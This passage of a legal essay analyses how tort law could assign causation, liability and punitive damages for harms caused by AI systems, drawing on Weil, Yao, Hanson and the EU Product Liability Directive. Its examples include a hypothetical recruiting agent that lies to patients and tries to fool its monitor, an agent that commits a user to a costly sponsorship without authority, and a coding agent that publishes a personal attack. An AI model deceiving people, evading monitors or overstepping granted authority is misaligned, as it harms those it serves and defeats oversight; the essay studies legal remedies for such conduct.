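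Weil argues that tortious-aspect causation will defeat many negligence claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan explains the argument with an example in which a developer carelessly skips some safety testing before releasing a model. The model then gives someone dangerous advice, and the person is hurt. The injured person must show that the model would have done no harm if the developer had run the tests, perhaps because the developer would then have held the model back or added safeguards.

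An omitted test would have prevented the injury only if it had revealed the flaw, the developer had acted on the result, and the fix had worked in the plaintiff's case. Suppose, for illustration, that each step was 75% likely given the steps before it. The chance that the test would have prevented the injury is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. This is below the more-likely-than-not threshold the plaintiff has to meet, even though each step is above it.

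A plaintiff needs to know less about a system's inner workings than Weil suggests. Weil concludes that developers should face strict liability because such systems are too opaque for anyone to trace how the developer's conduct led to the harm. But company records may show what the developer did after earlier models failed similar tests, and another company may have caught the flaw by running the same test on a similar model. The last step in the causal chain is the hardest to prove from documents, because no record can show how a repaired model would have treated these patients.

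Causation is easier to assess when the developer left out a safeguard than when it skipped a test. If the missing safeguard is a monitor that blocks false messages to patients, the jury can ask directly whether it would have blocked the messages in question.

### How courts relax the proof

Courts have faced this problem before, and Ramakrishnan argues that Weil gives them too little credit for solving it. When the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims, judges often let plaintiffs reach the jury with less evidence.

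One way is the heeding presumption. If a company failed to warn of a danger, courts presume that the injured person would have read and followed a warning, because the person can seldom prove it. The District of Columbia case *Payne v. Soft Sheen Products* (1985) is an example. This rule carries over easily to AI. If the developer knew that its agents sometimes deceived people and didn't tell the drug company, a court could presume that the drug company would have heeded a warning and supervised the system more closely. A court could go further and presume that a developer would have acted on a failed safety test. That seems fair, since the developer has the records to show otherwise. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the test would have found the flaw.

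In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, the jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan describes this "causal link" rule as especially favorable to plaintiffs, though other courts lean the same way to a lesser degree.

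The *Zuchowicz* rule fits AI cases well when the breach matches the injury. A developer that skipped its tests for deception, and whose system then deceived people, is in much the same position as the doctors in *Zuchowicz*. The rule would not fit if the system deceived people but the developer had skipped only its tests for help with biological weapons, even if it was just as careless. The plaintiffs would also need some evidence that skipping the test raised the risk. Doctors know that larger doses generally bring more side effects, but nobody may know whether a particular test makes the released model any safer.

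Courts sometimes make the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the motel, citing how culpable each side was and how hard it would otherwise be for the plaintiffs to prove causation. A lifeguard might have saved the swimmers, and would at least have been a witness. A developer that let an agent work unsupervised and kept no record of what it did would have created the same kind of gap in the evidence. The argument for shifting the burden is much weaker against a developer that kept good records and made one debatable choice about testing.

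Market-share liability is the least likely to carry over to AI. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. This made sense because the pills were interchangeable. AI models have different abilities and safeguards, and the operator's records usually identify the one involved. The closest parallel is an attack in which hackers used an unknown model that anyone could download. Even then, a developer's share of downloads would be a poor measure of how much of the danger it created.

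Judges and juries can also be lenient about proof of causation without naming a doctrine. Ramakrishnan observes that jurors usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weaker evidence of cause. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crewman fell overboard and was not missed until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain made no attempt to rescue him. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the crewman.

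This leniency depends on showing that the defendant did something wrong. Ramakrishnan speculates that under strict liability, judges might demand more evidence of causation and dismiss more cases. Relaxed proof will also make some defendants pay for injuries that would have happened anyway. It is easier to justify when the defendant destroyed or never collected the evidence than when nobody could have collected it.

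### Finding where the system left its task

The best record of an AI agent's conduct is often its timestamped interaction log, which shows what people asked it to do, what it wrote and which tools it used. Yao would make this log the main evidence in lawsuits over AI agents. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning, in which people who act together have individual plans that fit into a shared one. A court would look for the point where the system departed from the task its user had authorized.

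Yao proposes that the court ask four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or actions in the log connect the step to that goal? Was the step within the system's permissions? And did the system do something high-risk, such as spending a large sum or affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation?

If the step was an unauthorized way of reaching the user's goal, Yao compares the system to an independent contractor. A person who hires a contractor but doesn't control how the work is done is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility would tend to fall on the company that gave the system so much freedom. If the system instead took up a new goal, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for private business, which lawyers call a "frolic". The user would owe nothing, and the developer would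 be strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao applies this scheme to four incidents. In one, which *The New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorized means to an authorized goal. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending cap and did not need to ask for confirmation, but Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it general authority to spend.

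In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Because the lawyers themselves acted on the system's suggestions, Yao asks what they could see. The developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the program presented the invented cases as real without indicating any uncertainty, but most of the fault lies with the lawyers if the output included an instruction to check the citations.

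A third case, based on the allegations in *Garcia* and a related lawsuit, involves a companion chatbot that drifts toward encouraging self-harm without the user asking for it. Yao finds no chain of actions connecting the user's goal to that content, so he treats the drift as a frolic and assigns liability to the developer. The last case is mixed. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. The agent's operator had authorized it to write code and to blog, but had not reviewed the post. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer might bear the main responsibility if the system let an agent publish harmful claims without any review.

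These answers are conditional because Yao worked from complaints, court orders and press reports, without the full logs. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against the outcomes of real lawsuits.

In the drug trial, the log would probably show a chain leading from "recruit participants" to lying to them, so Yao would treat the lies as an unauthorized means, not a frolic. The attempt to fool the monitor is harder to classify. It might have been another way to finish the study or served a goal of the system's own. The log may not settle this, because a system that was deceiving its overseers could also have written misleading accounts of its reasons. Its messages to patients and its use of tools are better evidence than those accounts.

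The company that keeps the log also has a conflict of interest, because it is often the most likely defendant. Yao would require tamper-evident records. If a company kept poor records, the court could treat that as evidence of a defective design, assume that the missing entries were unfavorable to the company, or shift the burden of proof. Even a perfect log records only what happened, so it can show where the system went wrong but not whether a safeguard that the developer left out would have stopped it.

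### Running the system again

If the developer has preserved the model, an expert could test whether the missing safeguard would have made the harm less likely. The expert can recreate the situation, run the model in it many times with and without the safeguard, and compare how often it does harm.

Here is a hypothetical example. The developer of the recruiting system left out a monitor that would have checked messages to patients. An expert recreates the trial, and the system deceives a patient into joining in 40 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in 10 of 1,000 runs with it. The share of harmful runs attributable to the omission is

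(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%.

If the reruns accurately reproduce the real trial, a jury could find it more likely than not that the omission caused the deception. The 75% is a minimum, because if the monitor also caused a few new deceptions, it must have prevented more than 30 of the original 40.

The attributable share exceeds one half only when the safeguard cuts the rate of harm by more than half. If the monitor had reduced the harmful runs from 40 to 25, the share would be 37.5%. The patients could lose on this evidence under the ordinary standard, even though leaving out the monitor had raised their risk by 60%. When the breach is a skipped test, the experiment covers only the last step in the chain, so the patients would still need evidence that the test would have exposed the flaw and that the developer would have fixed it.

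Randomness can spoil the experiment. AI systems do not behave identically each time, so a second set of 1,000 runs might produce 33 harmful runs, or 47. With 1,000 runs of each version, a standard 95% confidence interval for the attributable share is about 50% to 87%, and the low end only just clears the legal threshold. If the expert had done 100 runs of each version and found 4 harmful runs and 1, the result would be almost useless, because it would be compatible with a monitor that made matters worse. With 10,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 69% to 80%. For misconduct that occurs once in a million runs, even 10,000 runs would be far too few.

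More runs cannot fix an inaccurate reconstruction. The expert needs the original model, instructions, settings and tools, and the log up to the moment before things went wrong. The developer may have retrained or deleted the model after the injury, and a newer version may behave quite differently. If part of the log is missing, each side will fill the gap with assumptions that suit it. Websites and other software that the system relied on may also have changed.

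The parties may also dispute the choice of safeguard. The patients' expert will want to test the best monitor available at the time, and the developer's expert will prefer the weakest one that a reasonable company might have used. The proper comparison is with the care the law required, so the jury may have to decide whether there was a breach before it can use the numbers.

People are harder to recreate than software. Nobody can rerun a vulnerable teenager's months of conversation with a chatbot, so the expert would have to use simulated patients, who may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that AI agents behave randomly, change through their interactions with users and adapt to new settings, which makes human and machine contributions impossible to separate. They would replace the search for causes with strict liability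 or no-fault compensation, run by whole enterprises or industries.

Medical researchers can establish that a drug causes side effects without knowing exactly what happened in each patient's body, so randomness alone does not justify giving up on reruns. The objection is stronger where the harm arose from a long relationship between a system and one person. Reruns are most useful for short, well-recorded tasks with a clearly defined safeguard, and least useful in the chatbot cases that now make up most of the lawsuits.

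### Dividing responsibility between developer, deployer and user

More than one company may have caused the same injury. Suppose the drug company in the hypothetical had switched off a rule requiring an employee to approve each message to a patient. The expert now tests all four combinations.

| Precautions in place | Harmful runs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Developer's monitor only | 10 |
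| Drug company's approval rule only | 8 |
| Both | 2 |

The developer's omission accounts for 75% of the harmful runs and the drug company's for 80%. These figures add up to 155% because either precaution alone would have stopped many of the same deceptions. A jury could find that both companies caused the injury, but it could not use the percentages in the table to divide the damages between them. To do that, it has to compare how badly each company behaved.

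Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts organize that comparison with a graph connecting the AI systems involved to the people and companies behind them, including those who developed, fine-tuned, deployed and used them. The graph would record each system's goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. A graph could help jurors see who made which decision, but they would still have to judge how much each decision mattered.

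Courts and juries could judge developers' and users' conduct against Yao's scheme. Developers would have to make agents ask before taking high-risk steps, show how uncertain their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep reliable logs. A user who knowingly switched an agent to autonomous mode would bear more of the blame, though not for every legally serious action the agent then took. Professionals would remain responsible for checking advice that came with adequate warnings. Yao concedes that requests for confirmation may not work well in practice, because people get used to clicking through them. A jury might therefore give less weight to a user's approval if the agent had asked for it fifty times that day.

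In the drug trial, the company running the study is the user, and perhaps also the deployer. Its share of the loss should rise if it ignored signs that the system was recruiting suspiciously fast, and the developer's share should rise if the company relied on a monitor that the developer had recommended. The patients should bear none of the loss, because the system lied to them about what they needed to know.

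### The European Union's new rules on proof

European law will soon make parts of this easier for plaintiffs. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and imposes liability without fault. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into use from December 9, 2026. A plaintiff must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Because the claim does not depend on a breach, the plaintiff need not show what a skipped safety test would have achieved.

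Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when it consists of millions of lines of logs.

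Under Article 10, courts must presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.
- The defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
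- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, or both, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt. A recruiting system's lies to patients would probably count as an obvious malfunction. The presumption about causation is less certain to help the patients, because liver damage is a typical result of a dangerous drug but not of defective recruiting software. They might have to argue that their case was excessively difficult to prove, and courts have not yet decided how difficult proof must be to meet that standard.

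A developer can still defend itself under Article 11 by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defense could matter a great deal in misalignment cases, and it would revive arguments about what testing could have revealed. But the developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if the defect came from software still under its control, including updates.

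The directive also simplifies claims against several companies. If more than one is liable, the claimant can collect full compensation from any of them, as in some American states. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another firm built it. The maker of a defective component, such as an AI model inside a larger product, can be liable too. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the claimant receives, though the claimant's own fault may. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. If the developer ran the drug trial itself in Europe with an unreleased model, the directive would seem to cover it, whereas an American product claim would probably fail.

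The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover money lost without any of these, so Heyneman would get nothing under it for his Davos bill. ActuIA, in *Agents IA* (2026), contrasts the new rules on injury with JPMorgan's policy of leaving clients to bear the losses that their AI agents cause.

A directive normally binds private companies only after a country has written it into national law, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from November, lists only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act. Germany published its law on October 27. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability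 Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not yet published a draft on December 4. In every country, products already on the market stay under the older rules.

National laws will also differ, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser versions. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive" difficulty, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to rule on this. Germany will allow the defense that the defect was undiscoverable, but Finland will not. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and regulators as well as the defendant. A court-appointed expert will be able to examine source code and training data without the other side seeing them, at least at first. A similar arrangement might let an expert rerun a model that its developer wanted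 to keep secret.

Britain is considering a similar change. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission advises on law reform, and its consultation runs until January 2027. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a split in the European Parliament over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

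Italy has gone ahead with its own rules. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since September 30, 2026, that lets courts order companies to hand over system logs and risk-management records in any civil claim over harm from an AI system. If a company refuses without good reason, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. Under the decree, courts also presume causation where the damage stems from a violation of the EU's AI Act. This presumption may have little effect at first, because the EU has postponed many of the act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

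## Calculating damages for a catastrophe that was risked but did not happen

If the drug-trial patients win, the jury will award them compensatory damages for their illnesses. Under Weil's proposal, it would then calculate a second sum for the catastrophe that the recruiting system might have caused. Weil set out the proposal in a January 2024 draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which is now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review*. Weil also published the formula and a worked example in shorter pieces in 2024.

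### Where the idea came from

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a factory's waste does $1 million of damage each time it leaks, but victims trace only one leak in four to the factory. If the factory pays $1 million for each traced leak, it pays for only a quarter of the harm it does. To make it pay for all the harm on average, a court would multiply the damages for each traced leak by four, so $3 million of the $4 million would be punitive.

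The managers' state of mind does not affect this calculation. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledged that this conflicts with existing law, which puts great weight on how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was.

Weil applies the same reasoning to another way of escaping liability. The factory escaped liability to most victims of its leaks because they never sued, whereas a developer whose AI caused a catastrophe would escape because nobody could collect the damages. Weil would therefore have courts charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened when its AI causes a smaller harm that they can still deal with.

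The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested something close to this in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. Hanson reasoned that such a specific disaster should have many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Heavy liability for near misses would then give owners a reason to prevent the disaster too. Hanson would impose strict liability, require insurance, and set damages by a formula:

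D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are constants that policymakers would fix in advance. The exponent k counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. (Hanson calls it N, but Weil uses N for something else.) Seven are about the system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

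Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3 and the patients lost $10 million in total. The recruiting system acted as an agent and deceived people, so k is at least 2 and the damages are at least $11 million × 3², or $99 million. If the jury also finds that the system had a wide scope and that its owners monitored it negligently, k is 4 and the damages are $11 million × 3⁴, or $891 million.

Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that the formula would limit discretion less than it seems to, because many of its conditions are matters of degree, and that weighting them all equally is arbitrary. Weil would rather have juries estimate the risk itself, however roughly, but would welcome a simpler formula that came close to the right answer. An expert could present such a formula to a jury, or a legislature could make it binding.

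### The formula and a worked example

Weil's formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the punitive damages for one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from all the uninsurable catastrophes that the defendant's conduct risked.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
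- CT is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct, to everyone it injured.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's kind of injury, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls for each 1% cut in that injury.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

In the example that Weil gives, 100 patients each lose $100,000. CP is therefore $100,000 and CT is $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so

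N = 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each patient suffered 1% of the compensable harm. The system injured all of them in the same way, so EP and EA are equal and their ratio is 1. Each patient gets

S = $2 billion × (1 ÷ 100) × 1 = $20 million,

on top of the $100,000. Together the patients collect the whole $2 billion.

If only 40 of the 100 sue, the developer pays $800 million in punitive damages, because CT still includes the patients who did not sue. A court that followed Polinsky and Shavell strictly would raise the awards to make up the difference.

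A patient who lost $100,000 would also end up with more than $20 million. Weil would let the law send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and Hanson thinks much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. The developer's incentive depends on how much it pays, regardless of who receives the money. But the patients and their lawyers must keep enough to make a long and expensive lawsuit worth bringing.

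### What elasticity changes

Weil includes elasticity because some injuries are more closely connected to catastrophe than others. If precautions that halve an injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2.

Suppose the recruiting system also misread a dosage table and injured another 100 patients, who also lost $100,000 each. Better arithmetic would have prevented those injuries but done little to stop a system from deceiving its owners. Say the elasticity is 1 for the deceived patients and 0.2 for the misdosed patients. CT is now $20 million and the average elasticity is 0.6.

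| Group | Share of compensable harm, per patient | EP ÷ EA | Punitive damages, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived patients | 1/200 | 1.67 | $16.7 million |
| Misdosed patients | 1/200 | 0.33 | $3.3 million |

The total is still $2 billion, but most of it now goes to the people whose injuries resemble the feared catastrophe. This works only if jurors weight the average by the size of each harm. If jurors take a simple average and one group is larger than the other, the awards will not add up to N.

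Elasticity changes how the patients divide the money but not how much the developer pays. If only the 100 deceived patients were hurt and their elasticity was 0.2 instead of 1, the average would also be 0.2, so the ratio would still be 1 and each patient would still get $20 million. Even if a jury decided that preventing this kind of fraud would hardly reduce the risk of catastrophe, the developer would still owe the full $2 billion under the formula.

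### Harm done or harm expected

Weil first describes CT as the total *expected* compensable harm, which suggests an estimate made before release. But Weil later says that finding CT only requires estimating the compensable harm the system has actually done.

These amounts are the same only if the failure was certain to happen. Suppose that when the developer released the system, it had a 10% chance of injuring the patients as it did and a 90% chance of injuring nobody.

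If CT is the harm done, it is $10 million and the patients collect $2 billion in punitive damages. But the developer has only a one in ten chance of having to pay, so before release its expected punitive damages are $200 million, a tenth of N, and it will treat the $2 billion risk as if it were that size.

If CT is the harm expected beforehand, it is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each patient's $100,000 is then a tenth of CT, so the punitive award rises to $200 million per patient, or $20 billion for all 100. The developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying that, so its expected cost is $2 billion, which equals N. This version gives the developer the incentive that Weil wants, and it amounts to Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier with ten in place of four.

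But $20 billion is well above the roughly $10 billion limit that Weil gives for insurance. Before release, a developer that could pay only $10 billion would expect to pay $1 billion, half of N. Weil designed the punitive damages to deal with awards too large to collect, but in this case the punitive damages would also be too large to collect.

Weil recognizes that the size of the catastrophe punitive damages can cover depends on how many warning shots occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm. With a $10 billion limit on insurance, that is $10 trillion, but with only ten warning shots per catastrophe it is $100 billion. In the example, a warning shot has a 10% chance and a catastrophe has a 0.2% chance, a ratio of 50 to 1. Punitive damages could then cover a catastrophe of up to $500 billion, half the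 size of the one the jury found.

### Building the estimate of N

Nobody can observe a 0.2% chance of catastrophe directly. Weil suggests that experts break N into pathways, meaning particular ways in which the system could have caused a catastrophe. For each pathway they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it, the chance that it would have done it if capable, and the size of the loss. They would multiply the three figures together and add up the results. Here is a made-up set of pathways that gives Weil's total:

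| Pathway | Chance it could | Chance it would, if it could | Loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power grids | 20% | 0.4% | $500 billion | $400 million |
| Help for terrorists building a bioweapon | 10% | 1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Escape from human control | 2% | 1% | $3 trillion | $600 million |
| Total | | | | $2 billion |

Weil calls such a total a lower bound, because scenarios nobody thought to include might add to the risk. The total is a lower bound only if the figures in the table are right. If the experts overestimated the chance that the system would help terrorists, the total could be too high even with some pathways missing. Experts can also count the same disaster twice. A system might escape human control and then attack the power grid, or its owners might lose control of it during a cyberattack. Experts could count either disaster as both a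 loss of control and a cyberattack.

Errors are likely to be largest in the "would" column, because the rates are small and a test may not resemble the situation in which a system would behave worst. If the true rate for the bioweapon pathway were 0.1% instead of 1%, that line would fall from $1 billion to $100 million.

Weil lists other signs of danger that evaluators could look for, including power-seeking, deception, long-term goals, resistance to shutdown and a tendency to collude with other AI systems. None of these has a dollar value, so an expert could use them only to argue that one of the probabilities should be higher or lower.

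The parties would also have to agree on which losses are large enough to include in the table. Weil would start with a low threshold and let the developer raise it. If a developer proved that it could buy a $100 billion insurance policy, N would include only catastrophes costing more than that, and ordinary compensatory damages would cover smaller ones.

### Putting a price on mass death

Most of the loss in such a table would come from deaths. US regulators value a death at around $10 million, a figure known as the value of a statistical life. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

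Weil gave Filan the example of a system that had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, and a one-in-10,000 chance of that is $1 billion. The deaths of 8 billion people cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is $80 billion. Extinction therefore accounts for nearly 99% of N, although it is a hundred times less likely than the other disaster. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at one in ten million, their damages figures differ by $72 billion, and no test result could settle whose estimate is closer.

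The $80 billion is also far more than an insurer would cover, even if a warning shot were certain. If coverage were limited to $10 billion, punitive damages could charge a developer in full only for extinction risks of about one in 8 million or less. The $80 billion leaves out future generations, whom some philosophers would count.

Tort awards for a death are much lower than the values regulators use. When someone dies, the estate can bring a survival action for losses the person suffered before death, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. Certain relatives can bring a wrongful death claim for their own losses. In almost every state, neither lawsuit covers the value of life to the person who died. If awards averaged $3 million per death, damages for the risk of killing a million people in Weil's example would be $300 million instead of $1 billion.

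Taken literally, these rules put the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because the victims would have no medical bills and no surviving relatives. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of the proposal would apply the rules that literally. State legislatures could fix this by adding the value of life to wrongful death damages. Courts could also decide that punitive damages need not match the compensatory damages that victims would have received.

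### What the developer should have known

Weil measures N by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. Because the measure includes what the developer should have known, a developer can't lower N by refusing to test its system. Weil accepts that there may be no single right answer, and would have the jury choose a figure from the range a reasonable person could have reached.

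Evaluators may use the injury to decide which pathways to study, but Weil says they should not change their probabilities because of it, since nobody knew about the injury when the developer released the system. This seems to conflict with one of Weil's defenses of the proposal. Weil argues that jurors are better placed than regulators to estimate the risk because jurors can see how the system failed, which is some evidence of how dangerous it was to deploy.

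An example with invented numbers shows how much the fraud can change N. Suppose 1,000 systems looked just like the recruiting system when their developers released them. Ten are badly misaligned, and each of those has a 20% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe if it stays in use. On average, the 1,000 systems would cause two catastrophes, which gives Weil's 0.2%. Suppose also that 100 of the systems defraud patients, including eight of the ten that are badly misaligned. Then 8% of the systems that commit fraud are badly misaligned. A jury that takes the fraud into account would put the risk at 8% × 20%, or 1.6%, and N would be $16 billion instead of $2 billion.

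Weil's rule requires the $2 billion figure. The jury can still use the failure as evidence of what the developer could have found out. If an expert shows that a cheap test available before release would have caught the system deceiving people, a reasonable developer would have known about the deception and estimated a higher risk. If no test of the time would have caught it, the jury should ignore the failure. Weil similarly told Filan that jurors can update on the failure but should not overdo it. This distinction is hard for jurors to draw after weeks of testimony about the fraud.

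The effect of the choice also depends on what CT means. The table still uses a 10% chance of a compensable failure. It shows the punitive damages after a failure, followed by the amount the developer would expect, before release, to pay.

| | N judged at release ($2 billion) | N revised after the fraud ($16 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| CT is the harm done | $2 billion; expects $200 million | $16 billion; expects $1.6 billion |
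| CT is the harm expected | $20 billion; expects $2 billion | $160 billion; expects $16 billion |

The developer should expect to pay $2 billion, and it will expect exactly that if the jury estimates both N and CT as of release. If the jury uses hindsight for both, the expected payment is fairly close, and is too low only because two of the ten badly misaligned systems never defraud anyone. If the jury uses hindsight for only one, the charge is ten times too small or eight times too large. Weil's rule for N therefore makes sense only if CT is also the harm expected at release, but Weil treats CT as the harm done.

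### The requirement of malice or recklessness

Under existing law, most plaintiffs could not use the formula, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Weil describes the standard as something like gross negligence, meaning conduct so bad that even an ordinary careless person would have avoided it.

Weil responds that the requirement does not fit the main purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. Calandrillo, in the *George Washington Law Review*, makes a similar economic case against requiring egregious conduct and against limiting the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. But Filan pointed out that Polinsky and Shavell had made their argument decades earlier and courts had not followed it. Weil suggested that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, so they are uncomfortable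 punishing a company that was merely careless or not at fault.

Some plaintiffs might meet the existing standard. Weil notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A plaintiff's lawyer would surely show it to the jury. But the developer's own test results would be much better evidence, because a general worry about AI doesn't show that the developer knew a particular system was dangerous. An internal memo with an estimated 0.2% risk of catastrophe would help prove both recklessness and N.

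State courts could drop the requirement, but in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* Weil sees no way for them to do so without dropping it for every kind of tort. This is one reason Weil expects legislatures to make the change. A legislature could also set the new rule before the first serious case, whereas courts have to wait for someone to sue. If AI systems improved very quickly, early lawsuits might come too late to influence developers.

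According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages*, 40 states have restricted punitive damages, 19 limit the amount, and five do not recognize them at all. A state that adopted Weil's scheme might therefore have to repeal a cap as well as the recklessness requirement.

### The constitutional limits

A state that changed its law would still have to satisfy the due process clause. In *BMW v. Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1996) struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man whose new car had been repainted without his knowledge. The award was 500 times his loss. FindLaw's *Punitive Damages After BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* lists the three things courts now check: how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the punitive damages to the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and the civil penalties for comparable misconduct.

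In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a jury awarded a policyholder's family $145 million in punitive damages against their insurer. The compensatory damages were $1 million, according to Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award, saying that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages will satisfy due process (quoted by the Federalist Society). FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision* notes that the Court suggested a lower ratio where compensatory damages are substantial.

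Weil's award of $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensatory damages is a ratio of 200 to 1, or 2,000 to 1 if CT is the harm expected at release. The 100 patients would collect $90 million in punitive damages (4.5% of N) at a ratio of 9 to 1, and $10 million (0.5% of N) at 1 to 1.

The Court did leave some room for exceptions. In *BMW v. Gore* it declined to draw a mathematical line, and it noted that BMW's policy had not threatened buyers with further harm. That would not be true of an AI developer whose system might have killed the patients. If the jury valued each patient's life at $10 million, an award of $20 million would be only twice the potential harm.

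But spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people, $2 billion of expected harm comes to 25 cents each, so all but 25 cents of each patient's $20 million is for risks to strangers. In *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that due process does not let courts decide other people's hypothetical claims as part of judging how reprehensible the defendant was. The Court worried, among other things, that several plaintiffs might each collect punitive damages for the same conduct. Weil's formula would avoid that problem by dividing a single N among the plaintiffs, provided every court used the same figures.

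Weil argues that a statute would help because due process is partly about fair notice, and a developer that had read the statute would know what it might owe. This is a good reply to *BMW v. Gore*, where notice was central. A legislature could also set a civil penalty for creating uninsurable risk, which courts could compare with the award. Neither step resolves the objection that the patients would be collecting for harm to other people. A charge payable to the government instead of the patients might avoid that objection, but it would raise its own constitutional questions and look more like a tax than a tort award.

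### Whether juries could produce a useful figure

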